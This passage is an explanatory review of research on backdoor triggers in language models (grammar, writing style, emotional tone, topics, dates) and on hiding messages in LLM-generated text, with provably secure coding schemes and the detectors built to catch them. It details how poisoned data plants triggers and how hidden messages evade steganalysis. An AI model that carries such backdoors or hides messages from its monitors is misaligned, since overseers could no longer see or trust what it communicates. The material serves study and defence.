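An attacker can also use sentence structure as the trigger while keeping the vocabulary ordinary. In HiddenKiller, an attack from 2021, a paraphrasing model rewrites each poisoned example to open with a subordinate clause, followed by a comma, a subject and a predicate. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) gives "when..." as a typical opening. According to *Invisible Textual Backdoor Attacks based on Dual-Trigger* (2024), this structure is the rarest of the twenty most common, which makes it easier for a model to separate poisoned examples from clean ones. The rewritten sentences are correct, though perhaps slightly stiff. Honest users write such sentences too, so the attacker has less control over when the backdoor activates.

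Chen and colleagues tested how a trigger's rarity affects an attack, using verb tenses as triggers. With the future perfect continuous ("will have been leaking"), the attack succeeded at least 97.3% of the time on three sets of reviews. They also tested the present perfect ("has leaked"). In one set, 44% of the reviews already contained that tense, and both attack success and clean accuracy dropped by about 10%. In another, 5.3% contained it, and attack success fell by 0.5%.

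Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Good Attackers*, describe a similar trade-off in text attacks generally. Inserted words are effective but make the text ungrammatical, while paraphrases read naturally but work less well. To get both advantages, they have a language model rewrite a text so that a chosen word, such as "beautifully", fits naturally.

More recent results suggest that grammar triggers can be reliable. In *When Emotion Becomes Trigger*, the HiddenKiller structure worked on 97–99.8% of triggered instructions across four models, again with 1% of the training data poisoned. HiddenKiller also remains a standard test for defences, and *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) uses it alongside rare words and a fixed phrase. A defence that does well on those three triggers could still fail against one based on style or topic.

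### Writing style and emotion

A style trigger runs through the whole text, so no single word reveals it. Early versions used a specialised model to rewrite examples in the style of the Bible or poetry, and *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* puts their success rate above 90%. Wei and colleagues instead used Llama 3.1, a general language model. They fine-tuned four open models to add a website link when a request was in a particular style, and tried six styles in turn. They tested the models on customer-support tickets, which were not used in training.

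The biblical style worked best, with a success rate of at least 97% and a false trigger rate of at most 2.5% in all four models. The rewritten text had low perplexity, and the odd-word filter flagged none of it. But fluent text can still be conspicuous. One rewritten question about databases mentions "the bond betwixt two or more entities", which anyone handling support tickets would probably notice.

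A legal style looks more natural as a trigger in an office, but it can also misfire more often. One model with this trigger produced the link on 13% of ordinary requests similar to its training data and on 73.5% of ordinary support tickets. An attacker who publishes a model for download cannot know what kind of text users will give it, and so cannot predict how often the backdoor will misfire.

Wei and colleagues also had to change the training procedure, which someone who only supplies training data could not do. The link is a small part of a long answer, so getting it right does little to reduce the loss. They added two terms to the loss, one rewarding the link after a triggered request and one penalising it after a clean request. Without these terms, five of the six styles worked no more than 11% of the time in Llama 3.1, against 98.5% for "cf". With them, the same five worked 63–94% of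 the time.

The attack in *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* needs only poisoned data. The attacker has a language model rewrite instructions in an emotional tone, such as hostility or excitement, without changing the request. With 364 of these rewritten instructions among about 36,400 training examples, the trigger worked at least 99.3% of the time in the four main models. To a reader, the instructions look like ordinary messages from a rude or gushing customer.

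The models might have learned only to spot capital letters and exclamation marks. To check, the researchers added such features to neutral requests and measured how often the target behaviour appeared, averaged over the four models.

| Input | Target behaviour |
|---|---|
| Neutral request | 0% |
| With capitals | 3.4% |
| With repeated punctuation | 5.8% |
| With emoji | 31.0% |
| With all three | 45.3% |
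| Full emotional rewrite | 98.4% |
| Emotional rewrite with these features normalised | 93.1% |

In a separate test, rewriting emotional requests in a neutral tone reduced the attack's success rate to zero. So emotional wording accounts for most of the effect, though emoji clearly contribute. The 0% for neutral requests is a poor guide to the false trigger rate in practice, because real customers also get angry, and the model can't distinguish their anger from the attacker's.

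### Topics, names and dates

A trigger based on meaning may not require any change to the text. The attacker chooses a subject, and requests about it set off the target behaviour however people word them. These requests are genuine questions, so they look ordinary to a reader.

In one method, Virtual Prompt Injection, the attacker takes questions about a subject, such as a politician, and adds an instruction to be negative. The attacker gets a capable model to respond, then deletes the instruction and keeps the slanted answers. A model fine-tuned on these questions and answers behaves as though the instruction were present whenever the subject comes up.

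Das and colleagues compared Virtual Prompt Injection with other attacks on Llama 2, using abortion, Joe Biden and OpenAI as subjects. GPT-5-nano scored how negative the answers were, from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.13 without a backdoor. Virtual Prompt Injection raised it to 0.37 or 0.48, depending on how the researchers formatted the poisoned answers, while two attacks with token triggers raised it to between 0.17 and 0.22.

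That comparison favours topic triggers, but other differences may explain part of the gap. GPT-4 wrote the training answers for Virtual Prompt Injection, while the other attacks used Llama 2's own answers. Two other ways of training a topic trigger, which also used Llama 2's answers, averaged 0.21–0.29. None of the attacks made the answers much more favourable (the best score was 0.10). Das and colleagues suggest that positive bias was hard to teach because the original answers were already positive.

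*When Emotion Becomes Trigger* reports much higher success, 98–99%, for a topic trigger and a date trigger. However, both triggers were fixed phrases, "Discussing OpenAI" and "Current year: 2024", at the start of each instruction. The results confirm that a model can learn a fixed phrase, but not that it would respond to the same topic or year expressed in different words.

If the trigger is a real topic or date, the attacker also gives up control over who activates the backdoor, because anyone who asks about the topic or includes the date in a prompt can activate it. That suits a propagandist who wants to reach as many people as possible. An attacker who wants sole use of the backdoor needs a trigger that nobody else would type by chance, such as a long random string or an encoded secret.

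## How is a message hidden in text that a language model writes?

Someone can hide an encoded secret in text by altering an existing text, as Alice did with her synonyms, or by having a language model write a new one, with the secret determining which words it uses.

### Altering an existing text

The smallest changes leave the wording the same. The sender varies the spacing, mixes British and American spellings, or inserts look-alike letters and zero-width characters, which can also serve as backdoor triggers. Yan and colleagues point out in their survey that copying and pasting the text, or converting the document, can destroy these messages.

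A message hidden in the wording of a text survives when the text is copied. A program can choose between listed synonyms, or blank out a word and have a language model propose replacements that suit the context. Paraphrasing programs switch between active and passive, reorder clauses, or translate a sentence into another language and back. The results can read well, but a sentence has few places where several wordings are equally natural, so it can hold very little of the message. *Neural Linguistic Steganography* (Ziegler, Deng and Rush, 2019) cites a figure of two bits per tweet. At that rate, sixteen characters of plain text (128 bits) take 64 tweets.

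A model that writes from scratch has a choice of words at every token. In an early system from 2017, Fang and others split the vocabulary at random into numbered bins. With eight bins, three secret bits pick a bin, and the program writes the most probable word in it. Every token carries three bits, even when no word in the chosen bin fits. In 2019 Yang and others replaced the bins with Huffman codes, which account for each word's probability.

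### A Huffman code for the next word

Huffman coding gives short codes to common items and long codes to rare ones. The program joins the two least probable items into one, and repeats this until a single tree remains. Suppose that after "The kettle is" a model allows four words:

| Next word | Probability | Code |
|---|---|---|
| on | 1/2 | 0 |
| boiling | 1/4 | 10 |
| new | 1/8 | 110 |
| cold | 1/8 | 111 |

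Alice first encrypts her message so that its bits look like coin tosses. If the next bits are 110, she writes "new". Random bits begin with 0 half the time, with 10 a quarter of the time, and with 110 or 111 an eighth of the time each. These frequencies match the model's probabilities for the four words, so she uses each word exactly as often as the model would without a message. Each word carries $\tfrac12 \cdot 1 + \tfrac14 \cdot 2 + \tfrac18 \cdot 3 + \tfrac18 \cdot 3 = 1.75$ bits on average.

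Bob runs the same model on the same opening, "The kettle is". He gets the same four probabilities, builds the same codes and reads "new" as 110. Then he adds "new" to the text and runs the model again for the next word.

The fit was exact only because every probability was a power of one half. Suppose the model gives "and" a probability of 0.6, "but" 0.3 and "so" 0.1. Their codes are 0, 10 and 11, so random bits select them with probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. Alice will write "so" 2.5 times as often as the model would.

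The distortion is worst when the model gives one token nearly all the probability. *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (Yan and Murawaki, 2026) gives an example in which "coli" is almost certain to come next. Huffman coding still gives it a one-bit code, so a random message selects a different token half the time.

### Two definitions of security

How much distortion is too much? Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treats the warden's task as a statistical test between two distributions, $P_C$ for cover texts and $P_S$ for stegotexts. He measures the gap between them by their KL divergence:

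$$D(P_C \,\|\, P_S) = \sum_x P_C(x) \log_2 \frac{P_C(x)}{P_S(x)}$$

For the three words above, the divergence is $0.6 \log_2 \frac{0.6}{0.5} + 0.3 \log_2 \frac{0.3}{0.25} + 0.1 \log_2 \frac{0.1}{0.25}$, or about 0.10 bits per token. (Starting from the stegotext distribution instead gives 0.13.) A system is $\varepsilon$-secure if the divergence is at most $\varepsilon$, and perfectly secure if it is zero.

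Suppose the warden accepts a fixed rate of false accusations and sees many independent choices like this one. By Stein's lemma, a standard result in statistics, the divergence then determines how fast her best test improves. At 0.10 bits, her chance of missing Alice's messages eventually halves about every ten words. If the divergence were zero, even unlimited text and computing power would not help her.

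Hopper, Langford and von Ahn proposed a more permissive definition in 2002. It allows the two distributions to differ, provided that no efficient test can exploit the difference. Write $\lambda$ for the length of the secret key. For every test $A$ that runs in a time polynomial in $\lambda$ and outputs 1 for "stegotext",

$$\bigl|\Pr[A(\text{stegotext}) = 1] - \Pr[A(\text{cover text}) = 1]\bigr| < \mathrm{negl}(\lambda)$$

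The right-hand side is a quantity that shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in the key length. This definition suits real systems, because Alice and Bob usually share a short key and stretch it into a long stream of random-looking bits. A warden with unlimited computing power could try every key, so the definition covers only the tests that a realistic warden could run.

### Arithmetic coding

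Ziegler and colleagues removed most of the distortion by running arithmetic coding, a data compression method, in reverse. They read the whole message as a binary fraction between 0 and 1. In an example from Shen, Ji and Han's *Near-imperceptible Neural Linguistic Steganography via Self-Adjusting Arithmetic Coding* (2020), the bits 101 stand for $\frac12 + \frac18 = 0.625$.

The model's probabilities divide the line from 0 to 1 into intervals. In the kettle example, "and" gets 0 to 0.6, "but" gets 0.6 to 0.9, and "so" gets the rest. Since 0.625 falls in the second interval, Alice writes "but". She then divides that interval according to the probabilities of the next word. If there are two equally likely candidates, the first gets 0.6 to 0.75, and she writes it. Bob narrows the line in the same way. Only one three-bit number, 0.625, lies in the last interval, so he knows the message was 101.

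Averaged over a long text, the number of bits a token carries approaches the entropy of the model's distribution, $-\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$, which is the most it can carry without distorting that distribution. For the three words, the entropy is 1.30 bits. The Huffman code carried more, 1.5 bits, because it distorted the probabilities.

Arithmetic coding still rounds the model's probabilities. Five of the eight possible three-bit messages fall in the interval for "and", so Alice would write it 62.5% of the time instead of 60%. She would never write "so", because no message falls in its interval. A longer message makes the first word's probability almost exact, but the interval shrinks with each word, leaving fewer possible messages inside it, and the rounding gets coarser again. Ziegler and colleagues used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, without altering its probabilities, and measured a divergence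 of $4 \times 10^{-8}$ nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Yan and Murawaki hid 128-bit messages in GPT-2's text by the same method and found an average divergence of 0.002 bits a token, with peaks of 0.03.

### Meteor, couplings and copies

Kaptchuk and others designed Meteor, published in 2021, around the second definition of security. The encoding starts afresh at each token. Alice encrypts the next few bits with a new random mask, reads the result as a number and writes the word whose interval contains it. Bob recovers only the leading bits that every number in that interval shares. The interval for "and" runs from 0 to 0.6, where the first binary digit can be 0 or 1, so he recovers no bits from that word. He recovers one bit from "but" and three from "so". The average is 0.6 bits a token out of a possible 1.30.

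Alice uses a fresh mask for each token because she sends the unrecovered bits again at the next token, and reusing the same randomness for several choices could leave a pattern that a detector could find. *Shifting-Merging* (2025) describes Meteor as perfectly secure but wasteful of entropy. However, Yan and Murawaki measured an average divergence of 0.04 bits per token, which conflicts with the claim of perfect security.

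To get to zero, Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues (2022), in *Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling*, asked what all perfectly secure schemes have in common. They proved that a scheme is perfectly secure if and only if it comes from a coupling. A coupling is a table of joint probabilities for message and text whose totals match the two original distributions. Here is one for a single secret bit and the three words:

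| | and | but | so | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Bit 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Total | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1 |

To send 0, Alice always writes "and". To send 1, she writes "and" a fifth of the time, "but" three fifths and "so" a fifth. The bottom row equals the model's own probabilities, so the warden learns nothing. If Bob sees "but" or "so", he knows the bit is 1. If he sees "and", the odds are five to one that it is 0, and he has to use later words to decide.

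Many tables have the right totals. With one of them, Alice ignores the bit and draws a word at random, which is perfectly secure but gives Bob no information. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues also proved that the table with the lowest joint entropy gives Bob the most information. Finding it exactly is computationally intractable in general, but fast approximations come within one bit of the lowest entropy. Their program keeps a running estimate of each block of the message and couples the next token with the block Bob is least certain about. The measured divergence was no larger than the computer's rounding error.

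Discop, which Ding and others published in 2023, keeps the probabilities exact with a simpler method. The key supplies a random number $r$ between 0 and 1. To send the bit 0, Alice writes the word whose interval contains $r$. To send the bit 1, she uses $r + \frac12$ instead, subtracting 1 if the sum reaches 1 or more. If $r = 0.2$, she writes "and" to send 0, or "but", whose interval contains 0.7, to send 1. Both positions are as random as $r$, so each word appears with the probability the model assigns it.

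Alice can send nothing when both positions land on the same word. With $r = 0.05$, for example, the positions are 0.05 and 0.55, which are both inside "and". This happens 20% of the time here, so a token carries 0.8 bits on average. *Provable Secure Steganography Based on Adaptive Dynamic Sampling* (2025) gives the general rule that sending $n$ bits requires $2^n$ evenly spaced positions that all land on different words. The probability of the most likely word therefore limits how many bits a token can carry. Discop can recover most of the lost capacity by arranging the words in a Huffman tree and making a series of two-way choices, but building the tree takes time.

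### Range coding with rotation

Yan and Murawaki return to a single shrinking interval and remove the rounding problem by rotating the message. A message of $l$ bits is a whole number $d$ between 0 and $2^l$. Before each word Alice takes a fresh pseudorandom number $o$ between 0 and 1 from the shared key. If the current interval starts at $L$ and has width $\Delta$, she replaces $d$ with

$$d' = L + \bigl((d - L + o\Delta) \bmod \Delta\bigr)$$

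For the message 101, $d$ is 5 and the interval runs from 0 to 8. With $o = 0.4$, $d$ moves up by 3.2 to 8.2 and wraps round to 0.2. This lies in the first 60% of the interval, so Alice writes "and". Because the rotated number is equally likely to be anywhere in the interval, she writes "and" with probability exactly 0.6, whatever the message. She continues until the midpoint of the interval is within half a unit of her number. Bob uses the words to find the same interval, takes its midpoint, undoes the rotations in reverse order and rounds to a whole number.

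The proof of zero divergence treats the offsets as truly random. In practice they come from a pseudorandom generator, so the guarantee is computational. A warden who could reliably pick out the stegotexts could also tell the generator's output from truly random numbers.

### Capacity and speed

Yan and Murawaki compared these methods on GPT-2. Each method hid random 128-bit messages in 1,000 texts and could use the model's entire vocabulary. Each text began with ten words from a web corpus. The zeros in the table come from proofs. SparSamp, from 2025, mixes the message with pseudorandom numbers and spaces out the results so that different messages rarely select the same token.

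| Method | Average KL divergence (bits a token) | Capacity (bits a token) | Share of entropy used | Speed (bits a second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic coding | 0.002 | 5.86 | 99.8% | 1,025 |
| Meteor | 0.042 | 4.17 | 72.0% | 950 |
| Minimum entropy coupling | 0 | 4.16 | 71.4% | 27 |
| Discop | 0 | 2.31 | 39.3% | 218 |
| Discop with Huffman tree | 0 | 5.58 | 95.2% | 44 |
| SparSamp | 0 | 5.74 | 96.8% | 1,268 |
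| Range coding with rotation | 0 | 5.93 | 99.98% | 1,555 |

At 5.93 bits a token, the 128-bit message that needed 64 tweets fits into about 22 tokens. Capacity and speed depend heavily on the model. With the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, which usually concentrates probability on fewer next words, range coding carried 3.57 bits a token at 146 bits a second. SparSamp was over twice as fast on the same model, at 326 bits a second.

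The ranking depends on the set-up too. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues found minimum entropy coupling generally more efficient than arithmetic coding, the reverse of the order in the table. They had restricted GPT-2 to a shortlist of probable tokens, and coupling takes more computation as the number of candidates grows.

*HiTMS* (Yan, Yang and Murawaki, 2026) speeds up the steps around the coding method by spreading secret messages over several replies that the model generates together in one batch. With eight replies at a time, hiding and recovering messages was up to 4.3 times faster than with one. The key determines which reply carries which message. Spare replies carry random filler, so the size of the batch does not reveal the number of messages.

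### What goes wrong between Alice and Bob

All these schemes require Bob to repeat Alice's calculation exactly. The tokenizer is the most common reason he can't. Alice's model might write "kettle" as two tokens, "ket" and "tle", but Bob receives only the letters. If his tokenizer turns them into the single token "kettle", he looks up the wrong code. Every later probability depends on the tokens before it, so the error can spread through the rest of the message.

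In 2022, Nozaki and Murawaki proposed an early remedy that removes any token Bob might confuse with the start of a longer one. Decoding then always works, but removing tokens distorts the model's probabilities again. A later method, SyncPool, groups such tokens into pools. The secret bits determine the pool, and random numbers from the shared key determine the token within it. This preserves the probabilities but reduces capacity, which falls to zero when SyncPool uses a model's full vocabulary. A third method, ReTokSync, makes a correction only when a mismatch occurs, but it can't guarantee perfect recovery. None of the methods that Yan and colleagues compared combines guaranteed decoding and unchanged probabilities with little computation.

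Numerical differences cause similar failures even when the tokens agree. A model can give slightly different probabilities for the same prompt on different hardware, and a hosted model can do so from one run to the next. A tiny change can move the boundary of an interval, or swap the ranks of two words and therefore their Huffman codes. Even on a single machine, Yan and Murawaki had to use high-precision arithmetic to avoid decoding errors. Their method also requires Alice and Bob to agree on the length of the message in advance.

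Bob also needs the model. Commercial services often do not reveal the probabilities, and a large open model takes expensive hardware to run. In some recent schemes, only Alice needs the model. Others work through an ordinary paid service by encoding the message in a choice of keywords, but Yan and colleagues describe both approaches as underexplored.

With a fixed prompt, the texts cannot adapt to the conversation, but if Alice changes the prompt, she has to send Bob the new one over a second channel that also needs protection. In the HiTMS system of Yan and colleagues, Bob sends the prompts openly and Alice hides the messages in her replies. This solves the problem if an exchange of questions and machine-written answers would look normal to the warden.

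An active warden can disrupt a hidden message without detecting it. If she changes a word, Bob feeds the wrong text into his model from that point on. *STEAD* (2026) presents a provably secure scheme intended to withstand such edits. It uses a diffusion language model, which fills in and refines many positions at once instead of writing from left to right. In the paper's tests, the scheme had higher capacity and robustness than comparable methods.

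A text with a hidden message can stop mid-sentence even if nobody has altered it, because most programs stop writing as soon as they have hidden the last bit. One of Yan and Murawaki's samples from Llama 2 breaks off after "The first thing". Their comparison with ordinary model text would not detect this problem, because they cut the ordinary texts to the same length. HiTMS avoids it by letting the model continue each reply with filler until the model ends it.

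### Model text and human writing

A divergence of zero means that the stegotext follows the same distribution as the model's ordinary output, but the text can still differ from human writing. Ziegler and colleagues acknowledge that security depends on the true distribution of natural language. Nobody has access to that distribution, so they measure divergence from the model's distribution instead.

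The total gap has two parts. Let $H$ be the distribution of text that the warden expects, $M$ the model's and $S$ the stegotext's. For a suitable measure of distance $d$,

$$d(H, S) \le d(H, M) + d(M, S)$$

The schemes above bring the last term to zero or close to it. The other term depends on the model and the setting. It may be small if the warden reads mail from people who all use the same chatbot, but large if she expects a prisoner's own letters. In that case, she can stop the correspondence because a machine wrote it, even if she detects no hidden message. In an extreme example from Cachin, encrypted bits are perfectly secure if the cover texts are also random bits, but no warden would let prisoners exchange random bits.

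Matching the model's distribution closely can make the text less convincing. One of Ziegler and colleagues' stegotexts, written as the continuation of a news article, describes Kim Il Sung as North Korea's first leader in nearly a thousand years. Their stegotexts diverged least from the model's distribution at about four bits a word, with the model's probabilities unaltered. Yet readers found the sentences as plausible as human ones only at one bit a word, with a setting that made the model choose its most likely words more often and so moved the text away from its normal output. More capable models should write fewer absurdities, but a sender must still choose between matching the distribution and convincing readers.

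Xiang, Ou and colleagues (2025), in *A Content-Preserving Secure Linguistic Steganography*, argue that even text from the most advanced models differs from natural text, so they don't generate any. Instead, Alice leaves an existing text unchanged and fine-tunes a language model until its predictions of selected words, made from their context, encode the message. Bob reads 0 where the model's top prediction matches the word in the text, and 1 where it doesn't. The warden has nothing to find in the text, but the secret is now in the model's weights, and Alice has to get the model to Bob.

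## How does steganalysis detect hidden messages, and how reliably?

A steganalysis program, or detector, computes a score for each text and flags the text if the score reaches a threshold. With $f$ for the scoring function and $\tau$ for the threshold, Yan and colleagues define the detector as

$$g(x) = \begin{cases} 1 \ (\text{stegotext}) & \text{if } f(x) \ge \tau \\ 0 \ (\text{cover text}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

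The warden sees only the text $x$, not the original that Alice may have altered. If the warden lowers the detection threshold, she catches more stegotexts but also flags more ordinary texts.

### Small differences add up

A program that lets secret bits steer a language model's choices is in effect a new language model with slightly different probabilities, as Dai and Cai (2019), in *Towards Near-imperceptible Steganographic Text*, point out. The warden has to tell the two models' outputs apart. The limit on how well she can do this is set by the total variation distance between the distributions of cover texts and stegotexts:

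$$d = \tfrac12 \sum_x |P_C(x) - P_S(x)|$$

The total variation distance $d$ between the distributions of ordinary texts and texts with hidden messages is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never produce the same text. If half the texts contain messages, no detector can be right more than $\frac12 + \frac{d}{2}$ of the time.

A single word usually gives the warden very little evidence. With the Huffman code for "and", "but" and "so", Alice wrote "so" a quarter of the time, while the model would have written it a tenth of the time. Suppose the warden sees ten such choices and flags any text with two or more "so"s. She will wrongly flag about a quarter of ordinary texts and miss about a quarter of Alice's. With a hundred choices, the expected count is 10 for an ordinary writer and 25 for Alice, and a cut-off of 17 reduces both error rates to about 2%. The error rates fall because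 the gap between the expected counts grows in proportion to the length of the text, while the random variation grows only with its square root.

The same holds for a language model's whole vocabulary. The KL divergence of a text is the sum of the divergences $D_t$ at each token, and Yan and Murawaki use this to bound the distance:

$$d \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln 2}{2} \sum_t D_t}$$

The bound limits how accurate any detector can be, given measured averages on GPT-2 of 0.002 bits per token for arithmetic coding and 0.042 for Meteor.

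| Length of text | Ceiling for arithmetic coding | Ceiling for Meteor |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 54% | 69% |
| 50 tokens | 59% | 93% |
| 100 tokens | 63% | none |
| 1,000 tokens | 92% | none |

A real detector may do much worse, because it has to estimate the probabilities from examples. With zero divergence the ceiling stays at 50%.

Accumulation also limits a sender who alters an existing file. If Alice changes a small share $r$ of its $n$ elements at random, the total divergence is roughly proportional to $nr^2$. To keep that constant as files get longer, she has to shrink $r$ in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, which leaves her about $\sqrt{n}$ changes. Under this square root law, a cover four times as long can safely hold a message only about twice as long. The law does not hold for every technique, although *Information-Theoretic Limits for Steganography in Multimedia* (2021) presents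 it that way. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) points to schemes whose capacity grows in direct proportion to length, and *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (2016) attributes such exceptions to Alice's ability to write the cover herself. Schemes that generate text with zero divergence are exceptions of this kind.

### From word counts to neural networks

Early steganalysts chose by hand what to measure. Messages hidden in extra spaces are easy to find, since a warden who knows the method can just look for irregular spacing. Messages hidden by swapping synonyms are harder to detect. In 2006 Taskiran and others attacked T-Lex, a program from 1998 that hides about a tenth of a bit per sentence by choosing between synonyms. They scored text with n-gram models, which estimate how probable a word is from the few words before it, and trained a classifier on the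 scores.

Wilson, Blunsom and Ker (2015), in *Detection of Steganographic Techniques on Twitter*, attacked CoverTweet, a system that Wilson and Ker had helped to design. CoverTweet hides up to four bits in a tweet by paraphrasing it, and human judges had failed to tell its tweets from genuine ones. The paper's detector took 203 measurements of each tweet, including word counts, word lengths and n-gram probabilities. It also checked which words appeared in the paraphrase database CoverTweet uses.

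The detector barely beat guessing on single tweets carrying one bit each. Wilson and colleagues report the probability that it scores a random stegotext above a random cover text, where 0.5 means guessing. The probability was 0.55 when CoverTweet ran automatically and 0.51 when a person picked the most fluent paraphrase. They then took the mean, variance, minimum and maximum of every measurement over 100 tweets by the same user, which raised the probability to 0.96 for the automatic version. Even when a person chose the paraphrases, this pooled detector was wrong only 21% of the time on tweets carrying four bits each.

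Knowing the method made detection much more accurate. In batches of ten automatically altered tweets, each hiding two bits, the paraphrase-database measurements alone gave an error rate of 21.7%, compared with 31.1% for the n-gram scores. Combining all the measurements reduced the error rate to 16.9%.

Since about 2019, most researchers have let neural networks learn which features reveal a hidden message. A convolutional network examines short runs of words and detects odd phrases. A recurrent network processes the text in order and can detect a word that fits badly with what came before. Later detectors start from BERT, a model already trained on a large body of text, so they need fewer examples to learn normal usage. Yan and colleagues surveyed 60 neural detectors and listed only five suited to large language models.

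A language model could be useful for steganalysis because it may notice when a text makes no sense, as a person would. Perplexity is a poor substitute for that judgement. Bai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Next-Generation Steganalysis*, found that human film reviews had an average perplexity of 254. Reviews with messages hidden by arithmetic coding averaged almost the same, at 262, while those hidden by Huffman coding averaged 119. A warden who looked only for surprising text would miss the Huffman reviews, because they are more predictable than human ones.

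### A detector built on Llama 2

*Linguistic Steganalysis via LLMs* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes LSGC, an example of how recent detectors work. LSGC takes a short instruction followed by the text to be checked. Llama 2 turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists once through its layers, which revise them based on the surrounding words. The numbers from the last layer are the features, and nobody has chosen what they stand for. A small added layer weighs them and produces two probabilities, one for "cover text" and one for "stegotext".

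For each hiding method and setting, the team collected 1,000 cover texts and 1,000 stegotexts, using 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. They trained the added layer and an adapter but kept Llama's own weights fixed. Another version, in which the model gives its answer in words, was about as accurate but took twice as long to train.

LSGC's accuracy was 92–99% on text from VAE-Stega, an older neural scheme that hides five bits a word, and 69–84% on text from LLsM, which uses a large language model to hide one or two bits a word. Part of the difference comes from the number of bits hidden per word. Going from one bit a word to two raised accuracy by 10 to 14 points in two of three LLsM settings, but lowered it by about three points in the third.

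The choice of detector also matters when somebody wants to show that a hiding scheme is safe. On film reviews with messages hidden by VAE-Stega's arithmetic coding, LSGC scored 97.4% and FCN, a detector from 2019, scored 57.6%. FCN is one of the five detectors that designers of hiding schemes use most often, according to Yan and colleagues, and all five date from 2019 or 2020. A scheme that passes such a test may only have met a weak opponent. (Llama 2 is itself old by now, so a detector built on a current model might do better than LSGC.)

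### Detecting messages or detecting machines?

Two recent sets of results seem to contradict each other. In *STLC-KG*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) combined a language model with ConceptNet, a public database of common-sense relations between words, to catch stegotexts that read well but are absurd. They compared human tweets, film reviews and news with text from GPT-2 fine-tuned on the same three kinds of writing. They used two hiding methods, arithmetic coding and adaptive dynamic grouping. The second sorts the vocabulary into groups of nearly equal probability and uses the secret bits to select one.

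Yan and Murawaki tested their own range-coding scheme and SparSamp, both of which have zero divergence. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on 5,000 pairs of texts for each of three language models. Each pair contained a stegotext and an ordinary output from the same model, cut to the same length. The prompts came from a web corpus.

| Test | Cover texts | Hiding method | Amount hidden | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
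| Wang and colleagues, tweets | Human | Arithmetic coding / grouping | 3.87 bits a word | 77.0% / 76.6% |
| Wang and colleagues, film reviews | Human | Arithmetic coding / grouping | 3.55 bits a word | 84.8% / 83.7% |
| Wang and colleagues, news | Human | Arithmetic coding / grouping | 3.49 bits a word | 85.7% / 84.5% |
| Yan and Murawaki, web prompts | Model output | Range coding | 3.6–5.9 bits a token | 47.7–52.6% |
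| Yan and Murawaki, web prompts | Model output | SparSamp | 3.4–5.7 bits a token | 47.6–51.8% |

The different hiding methods explain little of the gap. Yan and Murawaki measured a divergence of 0.00016 bits per token for adaptive dynamic grouping on GPT-2. At that rate, a detector could tell a 30-token stegotext, about the length of the news items, from ordinary GPT-2 text with at most 52% accuracy. Unless Wang and colleagues' version distorted the probabilities far more, most of their 84.5% must come from differences between GPT-2's writing and human writing. One of their stegotexts fits this explanation. It describes Steve Jobs presenting the iPhone 5, which came out after his death, and GPT-2 makes such mistakes even when no message is hidden.

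*A Plug-and-Play Method for Improving Imperceptibility and Capacity* (Pang, 2024) trained three kinds of detector to tell real film reviews from stegotexts written by four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, then repeated the exercise with the same models' ordinary output in place of the stegotexts. On reviews written with Discop, a zero-divergence scheme, the detectors had F1 scores of 81–88%. F1 combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of stegotexts caught. The detectors scored 80–91% on machine-written reviews with no hidden message, so they had learned to recognise machine-written reviews.

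An alarm from such a detector is not evidence of a hidden message, and a sender can make one less likely by adjusting the model's word probabilities. Pang's own method, FreStega, makes the model's choices slightly more varied and raises the probability of words that are common in the target kind of writing, which takes only about 100 sample texts. With FreStega, the F1 scores for Discop fell to 65–75%. For comparison, a detector that flagged every text would score 67% on a test set that is half stegotexts.

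Yan and Murawaki's near-chance results are consistent with their proof but add only limited support. If the test texts carried 128-bit messages, as in the paper's main experiments, those from GPT-2 were only about 22 tokens long. At that length, detection accuracy for arithmetic coding can be at most 56%, so an imperfect scheme might also have passed. The paper does not report how the same detectors performed on a scheme known to leave traces, which would have shown what they can detect. Three human judges did no better, with accuracies of 47–51%.

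### Unfamiliar writing and unfamiliar methods

In most of these experiments, researchers trained and tested the detector on stegotexts from the same hiding method and the same kind of writing. Yan and colleagues list unrealistic security evaluations among the field's open problems, but they mainly object that designers of hiding schemes compare stegotexts with a model's output instead of human writing.

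Training a detector on the method under test is defensible when the purpose is to judge a hiding scheme, because the scheme has to withstand a warden who knows the method. But the resulting accuracy is a poor guide to how the detector would perform on real mail, where the warden does not know which method Alice uses, or whether she uses one.

When Wilson and colleagues trained a detector on automatically paraphrased tweets and tested it on tweets paraphrased with a person's help, detection became unreliable, and pooling more tweets made it worse. They did not identify the cause, but pooling may amplify any consistent pattern, including a misleading one.

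The usual response has been to train and test on a mixture. When Wang and colleagues mixed their two hiding methods, accuracy fell to 70.7% on tweets, 74.8% on film reviews and 80.1% on news. LSGC scored 96.8% on a mixture of VAE-Stega texts about different subjects, but 67.9% on a mixture of LLsM texts with different settings. A mixture is a harder test than a single method, but the detector has still trained on every kind of text in it.

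Bai and colleagues tested detectors on collections of writing they had not been trained on. They fine-tuned language models on a mix of datasets, and in most cases these models beat older detectors that had been trained on the new collection itself. This is encouraging, although the older detectors were weak. Changing domain is hard because the texts can differ greatly. In their data, the average tweet had 11 tokens and a perplexity of 946, while the average film review had 26 tokens and a perplexity of 254, so a detector trained on film reviews may flag ordinary tweets as suspicious.

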